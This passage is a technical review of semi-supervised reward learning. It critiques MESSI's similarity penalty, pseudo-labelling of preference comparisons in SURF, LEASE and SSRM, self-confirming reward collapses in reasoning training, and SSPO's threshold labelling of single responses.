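Results generally improved as the pool grew, though the gain levelled off in some experiments. Results got worse with the third pool. Audiffren and colleagues attribute both trends to the information in the added trajectories.

Part of the effect may come from how the formula scales the penalty. The sum in R has (l+u)² terms but the divisor is only proportional to l+u, so with a fixed λ the penalty grows with the pool even if the new trajectories resemble the old ones. The graph covers pools of about 5 to 45, and going from 6 trajectories in total to 46 makes the penalty nearly eight times as large, while the term for the demonstrations stays the same. An experiment that divided by (l+u)² would separate the value of more data from the effect of a larger penalty.

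If the weight λ is too small, MESSI behaves like the baseline. If it is too large, the reward becomes so smooth that performance may fall even when the whole pool is expert behaviour. In the extreme, every trajectory in the pool gets the same reward, so the demonstrations do not affect their ranking. Audiffren and colleagues could plot this trade-off because they knew the true reward, but a user with one demonstration and no reward to test against has to guess λ.

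### Two rival ways to use the pool

The simplest alternative is to add the pool to the expert trajectories and fit the ordinary maximum-entropy method to everything. On the highway task this did worse than MESSI, even when half the trajectories in the pool followed the true reward and the rest followed rewards with weaker penalties. The ordinary method matches the average of all the trajectories, including those with worse driving.

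The other competing method uses expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model to them. In each round of Audiffren and colleagues' version, the algorithm computes the probability P(ζ | w) of every trajectory under the current reward, then refits the reward with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities. They tested variants with between 1 and 50 gradient steps per round. Every variant did worse than MESSI in all but a few rounds, because the early reward estimates were too inaccurate to give sensible weights and the errors grew as each round built on the last.

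This was intended to show that treating the problem as semi-supervised classification is a mistake, but it is weak evidence for that. A standard mixture model would compare how well the expert's reward and some other source explain a trajectory. Suppose half the pool is good, and a drive has a probability of 2% under the expert's reward and 0.1% under the others'. It then has a 95% chance of being good. If the probability is 2% under both, the chance is only 50%. The baseline gives the drive the same weight in both cases because it has no model of the other drivers.

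Audiffren and colleagues did not compare MESSI with SSIRL. In the paper they cite conceptual and practical problems with the older method, and on the poster they state that a comparison is impossible because SSIRL has no stopping criterion. That reason is not convincing, because by their own account the expectation–maximisation baseline has the same problem, yet they plotted it against MESSI round by round. They could have done the same with SSIRL. Whether MESSI is better than SSIRL on the same task therefore remains untested.

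They claim that MESSI improves steadily and that a user can safely interrupt it at any point. The graphs support this for helpful pools, but steady improvement doesn't guarantee a good result. With the third pool, MESSI still ended below the labelled-only baseline.

### The grid and the pit

The appendix repeats the tests on a 16 × 16 grid divided into 64 blocks of 2 × 2 squares, each with its own feature. The true reward is random and is negative in all but three blocks. Audiffren and colleagues report the same general pattern as on the highway, but their graph of performance against the good share covers only −1,300 to −1,250, so the methods differ by less than 4%.

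The scales of the other graphs suggest that the setting varied more than that. Performance lies between −3,900 and −3,500 in the graph over rounds, and between −1,700 and −1,540 in the graph over λ. These ranges should overlap if the default settings were the same throughout. New random rewards might explain the discrepancy, but they would also make it hard to generalise from any one graph. The underlying method is suited to almost deterministic problems, and this one is far from that because 30% of moves on the grid fail.

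In the pit problem, the agent must cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite one without entering the pit in the middle. The three features are the left edge, the right edge and the pit. The single demonstration goes round the pit one way, while the pool contains routes round it in both directions and routes straight across.

The demonstration alone gives the learner no basis for preferring the other edge to the pit, because the expert used neither. MESSI can learn the difference because Audiffren and colleagues designed a similarity measure for this problem, exp(−|n − n′|), where n and n′ are the numbers of turns in the two routes. The routes along the two edges each turn once, so their similarity is 1 and the penalty pushes the rewards of the two edges together. A route with three turns has a similarity of only 0.14 to either.

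MESSI's advantage was larger here than in the other tasks. But the similarity nearly reveals which routes are good, since the designers regarded a route as good if and only if it turns exactly once. Someone who knows that could label the pool directly. Even this rule is imperfect, because moves fail 15% of the time, so only about a fifth of ten-move routes would have no failed moves.

### What the similarity has to get right

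MESSI assumes that trajectories that count as similar deserve similar rewards, and that the pool includes behaviour like the expert's, instead of assuming two separate groups. Audiffren and colleagues recognise both assumptions. They warn in a footnote that MESSI would do worse than the baseline if the similarity were not smooth in the feature counts, and they recommend a narrow similarity when the user knows little about the problem.

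Suppose the similarity on the example road compares only the time spent in the right lane. The tailgater and the driver who stays in that lane without tailgating then have a similarity of 1 instead of 0.16. With w = (1, −1), the pair's contribution to the sum rises from 0.59 to 3.61, and its push on the tailgating weight also grows. Collecting more drives would make the problem worse, because it would add more pairs of safe and dangerous drivers who use the same lane.

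The poster describes MESSI as robust to different choices of similarity. But the published experiments use a single similarity function for each task, so they don't test whether a different choice would have changed the results.

Instead of designing a similarity by hand, one can learn it from people. *SIRL* (2023), whose name has no connection with SSIRL, uses people's judgements of which behaviours are similar to train a representation in which those behaviours lie close together. A robot can then use the same representation to learn the preferences of several people. This addresses MESSI's weakest point, but it requires people to compare trajectories, and a user might otherwise use that effort to label good ones.

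### Later methods based on similarity

*Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (2024) uses similarity to assign rewards directly. It spreads known rewards from a few data points to unlabelled data through a graph of related points. The method needs numerical rewards to start from, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

A larger group of methods compares each unlabelled trajectory with the expert's. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one by Luo and colleagues, which pairs the states of the two trajectories so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Each state then gets a reward based on its distance from the states it is paired with, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from the trajectories and these rewards. Unlike in MESSI, the pool hardly affects which behaviour is rewarded. It mainly provides data on what happens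 after each action.

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) reports that an even simpler rule, which sets a state's reward to minus its distance from the nearest expert state, often works about as well as the pairing method. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, this rule gave a normalised score of 87.0, compared with 65.6 for pairing, 94.7 with the true rewards and 29.8 for copying the recorded actions. On another set it scored 82.7, with large variation between runs, compared with 105.5 for pairing.

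The nearest-state rule ignores time. In the river problem, an expert's route to A would earn the same reward if it were reversed, because it would pass through the same places. Dong and colleagues also tested a rule that compares states only with those at the same stage of the demonstration. With fixed recordings, this rule made little difference when there was one demonstration, but it mattered more with more demonstrations. When the learner had to collect its own experience, the learner made little or no progress without some constraint on the order of states.

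Their tests also use a pool that always contains relevant behaviour. For each data set, they use the trajectory with the highest true reward as the demonstration and the whole set, with rewards removed, as the pool. The experiments therefore do not cover the case where nobody in the pool behaves like the expert, which is when MESSI did harm.

In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine a few expert demonstrations and unlabelled imperfect trajectories with knowledge from a different domain, such as another robot. Their method learns which states and actions correspond across the two domains, and an adaptive weight controls how much it relies on each. They report consistent gains on simulated robots.

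Training language models to reason raises a similar problem, with many questions but few checked answers. *TraPO* (2025) reports that simply adding 3,000 unlabelled questions to 1,000 labelled ones improved accuracy by only 0.6%. Its method instead tracks how often the model gets each question right during training, using the model's own provisional answers in place of missing checked ones. It selects the unlabelled questions whose success rates change most like those of the labelled ones. Two questions are similar here if the model learns them in a similar way, even if their wording and subject differ.

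Knowing what each demonstrator was trying to do can also substitute for a good similarity measure. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the learner a few expert demonstrations of a new task and many of related tasks, all labelled by task. The method rewards the learner for actions that a classifier scores as fitting the demonstrated task, and for moving closer to states the expert visited. Across navigation and manipulation tasks, it succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best alternative for each task. In the river problem, the equivalent would be knowing which routes were heading for B.

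## Labelling unlabelled comparisons with the reward model's own predictions

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and pairs to compare are cheap while judgements are expensive. Any two recordings make a pair, and a language model can write as many responses as needed. The pool in this case consists of pairs that nobody has compared. The usual way to use it is pseudo-labelling, which treats the reward model's own predictions as the missing judgements:

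1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs.
2. For each unlabelled pair, predict which item a judge would prefer, and with what probability.
3. Keep the pairs where this probability is above a threshold, and use the predictions as labels.
4. Retrain the model on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs together, and return to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If two drives' scores differ by 3, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring one a 95% chance of winning, so the learner adds the pair to the training set as if a judge had chosen that drive. If they differ by 0.3, the chance is only 57% and the learner leaves the pair out.

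The learner rounds the 95% up to 100%. If it kept 0.95 as the label, the model would already fit the pair perfectly and retraining would change nothing. A label of 1 pushes the two scores further apart, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. This quantity is 0.05 for the pair whose scores differ by 3 and 0.43 for the pair whose scores differ by 0.3, so without a threshold the less reliable label would push about nine times as hard.

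### Entropy minimisation

We can treat a pair as a single point by subtracting the second drive's features from the first's. The boundary between "first preferred" and "second preferred" is where the score difference d is zero. When the label is the model's own prediction, the pair's loss is

log(1 + exp(−|d|))

This loss is 0.69 on the boundary, 0.55 at a difference of 0.3 and 0.05 at a difference of 3. It is a smooth version of the hat loss, so it also favours boundaries that run through sparse regions. With a threshold, pairs near the boundary contribute no gradient, much like drives under the flattened hat in Newton's method.

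*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a form of entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 1 bit for an even chance, 0.98 bits for a 57% chance and 0.28 bits for a 95% chance. Training on confident pseudo-labels lowers the entropy of predictions on the pool, which helps if the true boundary lies where there are few pairs.

Randomly drawn pairs do not fit the cluster assumption well. If both drives in each pair come independently from the same source, score differences are densest at zero, however the scores are distributed. (The density at a difference t is ∫p(x)p(x − t)dx, which is largest at t = 0 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The decision boundary is also at zero, so it runs through the densest region.

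If the drives fall into two groups, good and bad, the pairs can still form useful clusters. When half of the drives are good, half of the pairs compare a good drive with a bad one, and these mixed pairs form a cluster on each side of the boundary. The other pairs compare drives from the same group and lie near the boundary. When only 10% of the drives are good, mixed pairs make up 18% of the pool. The threshold discards the pairs near the boundary and keeps the outer clusters. But it would leave a gap around the boundary in any pool, so the gap is not evidence that the drives form groups.

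### SURF on simulated robots

Park and colleagues built SURF for robots that learn from comparisons while they practise. The pool comes from the robot's own past behaviour. For one labelled and one unlabelled pair, the loss is

L(labelled pair, judge's label) + λ · L(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label) · [p > τ]

where L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and the bracket is 1 if the predicted probability p exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 1 and used four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one in every training batch. The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, which requires a score difference of 4.6 or 6.9.

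Such thresholds require a very reliable judge. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps every prediction at 95%, so no pair would pass. SURF did not face this problem because its judge was a program, rather than a person, and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

SURF also makes extra training data by cropping clips. It cuts each 60-step clip to a random length between 45 and 55 steps, starting at a random point, and keeps the original label. Both clips in a pair are cut to the same length because a clip's score is a sum over its steps. This method assumes that the judge would still prefer the same clip after cropping. That is reasonable for walking but riskier for driving, where the preference might depend on a near-collision in the last few steps.

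The tests covered six manipulation tasks and three walking or running tasks, with between 100 and 10,000 comparisons. The baseline was PEBBLE, the earlier method that SURF extends, which uses only labelled comparisons. Park and colleagues report that SURF did better than PEBBLE on every task with the same number of comparisons. On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to do as well as a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500 according to its original paper.

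Cropping accounts for part of these gains. In a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone, and the combination worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. Performance fell when the threshold was 0.95. It also fell slightly when there were seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the pool. The averages come from five runs.

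### LEASE and the cost of a wrong label

In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that has only fixed recordings and cannot let the robot practise. The learner trains a model of how the robot moves, simulates new trajectories with it under the current policy, and pairs them to form the pool.

LEASE uses three reward models. It accepts a pair only if their average confidence is above one threshold and the standard deviation of their predictions is below another. Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.75 that the same drive is preferred. The average is 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.85, but the standard deviation is at least 0.11, so LEASE rejects the pair because its limit is 0.05 or 0.08. The standard deviation test adds little when the confidence threshold is strict. If three probabilities average more than 0.95, their standard deviation cannot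 exceed about 0.09, so a limit of 0.08 rejects almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. If at most a fraction η of them are wrong and no pair can add more than Ω to the loss, the average loss on the pool differs from its value with true labels by at most

η · Ω

The same term appears in their bound on the reward model's error on new pairs. Unlike another term in the bound, it does not shrink as the pool grows, so a larger pool cannot compensate for a constant share of wrong labels.

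They argue that a high threshold keeps both factors small. It should reduce η, but each remaining mistake distorts the loss more. A wrong pseudo-label changes the loss by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the score difference, so a mistake at a difference of 3 distorts the loss ten times as much as one at 0.3. If the model is calibrated, the expected distortion per pair is 0.046 when it predicts 99% and 0.147 when it predicts 95%. But if 13% of its 95% predictions are wrong, the expected distortion for those pairs is 0.38.

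The experiments tested 100 labelled comparisons, with and without the simulated pool, against 2,000 labelled comparisons. Labels came from crowd workers for locomotion and from the true reward for a simulated hand. CQL and IQL are standard methods for learning a policy from fixed recordings. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert one.

| Task and policy method | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with pool |
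|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The pool helped on average in all four rows, but the gains are less certain than they look. About 70% of the improvement in the first row comes from one of the six data sets, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1 across three runs. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. When Liu and colleagues ran the original code of the 2,000-label method on the same 100 labels, it averaged 62.8 on locomotion with CQL, which cuts the improvement from 5.0 points to 1.6. On one half-cheetah data set, it outscored LEASE by 58.9 to 53.2.

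The filter only slightly improved the accuracy of pseudo-labels in three hand tasks. Accuracy was 85.4% with no filter, 86.0% with the confidence threshold alone and 87.4% with both tests. The text reports improvements of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% on the three tasks, but the differences in the table are 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points. If the 87.4% figure describes the accepted pairs, the reward model was also overconfident, because the confidence threshold for these tasks was 0.95.

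Without a filter, adding the pool made the reward model less accurate than training on the 100 labels alone. Its predictions shrank to a narrow range, which Liu and colleagues describe as a training collapse. The effect on policies was mixed. On the same half-cheetah data set, IQL scored 59.1 with labels alone, 54.5 with unfiltered pseudo-labels and 60.2 with the filter. CQL's corresponding scores were 48.3, 49.9 and 53.2.

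### SSRM for language models

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the procedure to reward models for text and called it SSRM. Two of their three models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, received a prompt with responses A and B, and the probability they gave to each letter served as the preference. For these two models, they took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public data sets and hid most of the labels. The third model, PairRM, already compared responses, and it trained on a different set of pairs, none of them labelled.

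The threshold was a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the current model relabels the pool, and training restarts from the original model. The test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Before using the pool | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
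|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

The Llama result is the strongest evidence for pseudo-labelling in these experiments. Llama scored slightly higher with 43,750 labels and the pool than with 175,000 labels alone (83.7%), so the pool helped about as much as 131,000 more labels. He and colleagues chose the smaller labelled set for this model because 175,000 labels, a quarter of the full set, left little room for improvement. The gain therefore shows what a pool can add when labels are scarce, and it would probably have been much smaller with 175,000 labels.

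The better reward model also led to a better language model. He and colleagues trained another language model using Gemma's pseudo-labels, and it scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test judged by GPT-4. The score was 1.76 when the labels came from the reward model that had not used the pool.

For Llama, the number of accepted pairs grew from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third. This increase could simply mean that the model was becoming overconfident. He and colleagues still had the hidden labels, so they could check this for Gemma, and they found that its predicted probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely after three rounds than before.

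Average accuracy hid a persistent failure in one category of difficult chat questions. Training on the labelled pairs lowered Gemma's accuracy there from 50.0% to 36.0%, and it was still 35.7% after three rounds of pseudo-labelling. Even with all the labels, it reached only 37.5%. He and colleagues explain that this category favours simple answers while the ordinary chat category favours long ones, and that a small model struggles to satisfy both.

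PairRM's accuracy in the same category fell from 53.3% to 43.0% during pseudo-labelling, while its accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. He and colleagues suggest that the pool filled a gap in the model's earlier training data. PairRM produced all the labels itself, so the pool added new examples but no new judgements.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Suppose the reward model wrongly prefers drives in the right lane, even when the driver tailgates. In one unlabelled pair it scores the tailgater 2.5 higher, which gives a confidence of 92%. In another the difference is 1.8, which gives 86%. With a threshold of 90%, only the first pair receives a pseudo-label. Retraining on that label widens the first pair's score difference, and because the second pair has similar features, its difference might grow to 2.3, which gives 91%. The model would then train on both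 pairs in the next round as evidence that tailgaters in the right lane are better.

A threshold can't detect this, because it depends on how far apart the scores are, not on how often the preferred item is really better. Confidence matches accuracy only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence are correct. Multiplying every score by eight would turn the difference of 0.3 into 2.4 and raise the confidence from 57% to 92% without changing which item the model prefers.

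A small labelled set makes this kind of inflation likely. If the reward model already agrees with every labelled comparison, scaling up its scores improves the fit further, so training keeps raising the scale until something stops it. SURF limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, but the total rewards of two 50-step segments can still differ by 100, and a difference of 4.6 is enough to pass a threshold of 0.99.

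Good calibration on average is not enough either. A model could be right on 95% of its confident pairs overall but wrong on nearly all the pairs with a tailgater in the right lane. Gemma's performance on difficult chat questions suggests that such concentrated errors occur in practice.

Researchers have measured only a few failures with preference pairs. For example, SURF performed worse with a lower threshold or a larger unlabelled batch, and LEASE's reward model collapsed without its filter. He and colleagues warn that poor pseudo-labels could spread errors through later rounds. They say their threshold substantially mitigates this, but they tested only one threshold. They also write that training on the entire pool would leave performance unchanged. This would follow if the labels were the predicted probabilities, but it conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that unfiltered labels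 did harm.

### Collapses in training for reasoning

Researchers have measured much worse failures in a related setting, where a language model learns to reason without checked answers. The model attempts each question several times, and attempts that match the most common answer receive a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

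The rewards can start out much more accurate than the answers. In one case in the review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong attempts rarely agreed with a wrong majority. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) gives a formula that explains how this advantage can disappear. If the majority answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

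share of attempts with the majority answer + share with the correct answer

If 10% of attempts give the wrong majority answer and 5% give the right one, 15% of the rewards are wrong. If training raises the majority answer's share to 80% while the right answer's share stays at 5%, 85% of the rewards are wrong. When the majority answer is right, greater agreement doesn't increase the share of wrong rewards.

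*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this loop by treating a model's own wrong answers as correct. Average reward was 149% higher than with clean data, and the entropy of the model's choices was 9% lower. So rising reward and falling entropy don't show that the labels are right.

These collapses do not show that pseudo-labelled comparisons must fail the same way. SSRM uses a fixed set of pairs, so the reward model cannot influence which responses enter the pool. SURF and LEASE are closer to the reasoning experiments because their reward models shape the policy that produces the next pairs. Park and colleagues report no collapse, and Liu and colleagues report one only for the reward model trained without the filter.

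### Breaking the loop

Several newer methods are meant to stop old errors from accumulating. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) changes its selection rule as the reward model improves, and can stop when no more pairs pass the filter. *GRAM-R²* (2025), whose reward model generates reasons for its preferences, takes a majority vote over several runs before accepting a label. *PerSPL* (2026) replaces all its pseudo-labels in each round and recalibrates using only labelled pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) extends pseudo-labels to single responses.

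Votes and ensembles reduce errors that vary from run to run or from model to model, but they cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share, which is likely when they learn from the same few labels. SURF's way of choosing questions has the same weakness, because it sends the judge pairs on which its reward models disagree and assigns pseudo-labels to pairs whose predicted preferences have high confidence. If the models are all confidently wrong about a pair, it receives a wrong pseudo-label and is unlikely to reach the judge.

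New human labels are most valuable on those pairs. If the model gives the wrong drive a 95% chance, a judge's correction pushes with a force of 0.95, about 20 times the force of a pseudo-label on a similar pair. A judge's label that confirms the model's 95% prediction pushes with a force of only 0.05. This may explain why, in *Checking the Checkers*, buying labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random.

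Doubtful labels can also help when they are used to adjust weights. In the same review, an automatic checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved on majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test when it was used to weight each vote, but made results worse when it was used to discard answers. SURF, LEASE and SSRM all use hard cut-offs, so it would be worth testing whether weights work better for preference pairs too.

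Pseudo-labels can also come from a source other than the reward model. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares video clips using a model pretrained on large collections of video. The method matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones to minimise the total distance between matched clips, then transfers the judges' preferences from the labelled clips to the unlabelled clips matched with them.

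Suppose a judge preferred clip B to clip A, and the pool contains clips C and D. The method matches 80% of C to A and 20% to B, and it matches 20% of D to A and 80% to B. The evidence that D is better is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the evidence that C is better is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The preference score is the difference, 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method keeps the pair if the score's absolute value exceeds a threshold.

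The reward model plays no part in the labelling here, so its errors cannot feed back into its own training labels. The method relies on visual similarity instead, so it has the same risk as MESSI if clips that look alike differ in quality. It also requires every labelled clip to receive an equal share of the matches. If each judged pair has a clear winner and no clip appears twice, half of the matching weight in the pool goes to preferred clips, even if hardly any of the pool is good. Luu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with ten labelled pairs and a pool of 10,000 or 50,000, but in the simulated tasks the judge was again a program with access to the true reward.

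## Learning preferences from single demonstrations without a rival

Pseudo-labelling a comparison requires two responses to the same prompt, but much of the text developers use to train language models has only one per prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses, and all of them count as worth copying. A learner that also has a few comparisons could be more selective by estimating which of these single responses would have won a comparison.

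Lee, Lim and colleagues propose a method for this, SSPO, in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. They give each response in the pool an imaginary rival whose score is exactly at a threshold δ. A response with score r then beats its rival with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − δ)))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with δ in place of the second score. The score comes from the language model being trained. It is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the response, multiplied by a constant. SSPO takes this score from SimPO, an earlier method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

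Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw some labelled pairs and some single responses from the pool, and score them all.
2. Estimate one density curve for the winners' scores and another for the losers', by placing a small bell curve at each score and adding them up.
3. Find the threshold with the least estimated error, which is the assumed share of winners times the fraction of winners below δ, plus the assumed share of losers times the fraction of losers above it.
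4. Label each response from the pool as winning if its score is above the threshold and losing if not.
5. Update the model on a weighted sum of the loss on the pairs and the loss on the pseudo-labelled responses.

A running average keeps the threshold from jumping between steps. The labelled pairs have all the weight at first, and their weight then decays exponentially towards their share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 pairs and 20,786 single responses. However, the decay rate that Lee and colleagues list for Mistral, one of their models, would reduce the weight only to about 51% by the end of training, if each model update counts as one step.

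SSPO labels every response, including those very close to the threshold. As with pairs, a pseudo-label pushes hardest where the model is least certain, so these doubtful labels have the most influence. The push is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.05 for a score 3 above it. According to the paper's appendix, the push is strongest for responses far above the threshold, but this contradicts the paper's own formula.

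### What the threshold theorem requires

Lee and colleagues justify the threshold with a theorem. It gives conditions under which some threshold has every labelled winner above it and every labelled loser below it, with probability at least 1 − α. They assume that the scores within each class are independent and that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. (The paper calls σ² the variance proxy.) The chance that any one score strays further than t from its mean in the wrong direction is then at most exp(−t²/2σ²). Adding up these chances for n winners and n losers, and putting the threshold halfway between the two means, gives the distance the means must be apart:

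2σ · √(2 ln(2n/α))

For 600 pairs, σ = 1 and α = 0.1, this is about 8.7 standard deviations. Exact bell curves would still need about 7.5.

Real reward models fall far short of this. Suppose a model ranks 84% of pairs correctly, about as well as the Llama model that He and colleagues trained with pseudo-labels. If winners' and losers' scores follow independent bell curves of equal width, their means are only 1.4 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold mislabels 24% of responses. At a distance of 8.7 standard deviations, it would mislabel fewer than one in 100,000.

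The required distance also grows with the number of labels, from 6.5 for ten pairs to 9.7 for 6,000. This is because the theorem requires a threshold that makes no mistakes on any label, even though more labels should make a good threshold easier to find.

The theorem therefore restates the cluster assumption, with the score as the only feature. If the scores of winners and losers form two groups that are very far apart, a threshold can separate them. The theorem does not show that the scores form such groups, and it covers only the labelled responses, not those in the pool. Lee and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation for cases where the model has already learned to separate winners from losers by a sufficient margin.

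A threshold with the least error exists under much weaker conditions. If the two classes are equally common and winners score higher on average, some threshold does better than giving every response the same label. But the learner also needs an estimate of how much error remains.

Lee and colleagues also plot the two sets of scores during training on business questions. The curves overlap heavily at step 100 and separate clearly later. But training pushes winners' and losers' scores apart by design, so this separation is weak evidence that the labels in the pool are correct.

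### Experiments with SSPO

In an artificial task, each prompt was a list of ten random words, and the shortest word was preferred to the longest. GPT-2 small had 1,000 unlabelled examples to learn from. With ten labelled pairs, SSPO ranked 84.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.2% for the best method that used only the labelled pairs. With 100 pairs, the figures were 96.0% and 84.6%. With 1,000 pairs, SSPO no longer had an advantage (98.3% and 98.6%).

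When Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in half of the ten pairs, SSPO still scored 75.7%, which they take as a sign of robustness. But labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which word is better, so the accuracy must have come from something else. For example, GPT-2 may already have favoured short words. Lee and colleagues also chose the final model by its validation loss, which would have provided some correct information if the validation labels were clean. Using 100 pairs labelled this way lowered accuracy to 56.3%.

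The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons between responses to general instructions. Lee and colleagues kept 1% or 10% of these comparisons and took the pool from UltraChat, a set of conversations for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives Mistral's length-corrected win rate, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to instructions. DPO is a standard method for training on comparisons. SPA has the model write extra responses and label them itself.

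| Method | Use of the UltraChat pool | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | none | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| DPO | none | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SPA | none | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with fine-tuning | copy every response | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO with fine-tuning | copy every response | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | label by threshold | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 pairs, SSPO beats the first three methods even when they have ten times as many, a result the paper's abstract highlights. But the fourth and fifth rows, which appear only in an appendix, show that most of the gain doesn't depend on the threshold. With 611 pairs, fine-tuning on every response in the pool raises DPO from 17.0 to 26.5, and SSPO scores only 0.2 points higher. With 6,113 pairs, SSPO's lead is 0.5 points. Its lead over SimPO with fine-tuning is larger, at 1.6 and 2.7 points, and this may be the fairer comparison because SSPO uses SimPO's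 loss on the pairs. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so it isn't clear whether the smaller differences are real.

This makes sense if most of the pool is good. People collect fine-tuning data because they consider it worth copying, so a method that labels everything as good may make few mistakes. The paper's case study fits this explanation. The model trained with SSPO was asked how to sew on a button and gave a list of materials and numbered steps, much like a response to a similar question in the pool.

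The labelled-only baselines were also at a disadvantage because they received fewer updates. DPO made one pass through 611 pairs in batches of 64, which is about ten updates, whereas SSPO made about 670. Training a baseline for longer on the same pairs would show how much this mattered.

The claim about using a tenth of the labels does not hold for every model. With Llama 3 and 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8, about the same as He and colleagues' SSRM (14.9). The best labelled-only method scored 16.7 with 6,113 pairs. On the ten-point MT-Bench, using Mistral, SSPO scored 7.7 and DPO 7.6 with either number of pairs, while SSRM scored only 5.4 and 5.5.

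Gradually shifting weight to the pool helped slightly. Fixing the labelled pairs' weight at one half instead lowered Mistral's win rate from 26.7 to 26.0 with 611 pairs, and from 30.0 to 29.3 with 6,113.

SSPO also needs an assumed share of good responses in the pool. This share affects both where the threshold falls and how much each pseudo-label counts, so a share of 0.9 gives responses labelled winning nine times the weight of those labelled losing. With 6,113 pairs, Mistral scored 25.6 with an assumed share of 0.1, 30.0 with 0.5 and 25.7 with 0.9. Lee and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a safe default, and SSPO beat the methods that don't use the pool even with the worst values. Copying all of UltraChat worked nearly as well as SSPO, which should not have happened if half of it were poor, so the best value is not an estimate of how much of the pool is good.

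### Why one threshold may not suit every prompt

SSPO applies the same threshold to scores from different prompts, but comparisons only give the relative scores of responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the added amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

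Xu, Wei and colleagues point out in *PerSPL* that this matters as soon as a learner has to label single responses. They give an example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 101 | 100 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly. Of the four ways to match a winner with a loser, including across prompts, three are in the right order. The fourth is wrong because the winner for prompt b scores 1 and the loser for prompt a scores 100. A threshold of 50 would label both responses to a as winning and both responses to b as losing, so half the labels would be wrong. Even the best single threshold gets one of the four labels wrong. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual test of a reward model, cannot detect this problem.

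The level of SSPO's scores varies with the prompt because some answers are more predictable than others. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a correct date a typical probability of 0.9 and those of a wrong date 0.8, while a good poem gets 0.4 and a poor one 0.3. Multiplying the logarithms by 10, as SSPO does, gives scores of −1.1 and −2.2 for the dates and −9.2 and −12.0 for the poems. With a threshold of −5, both dates count as winning and both poems as losing. Standardising all the scores together would not help, since it moves the threshold along with them.

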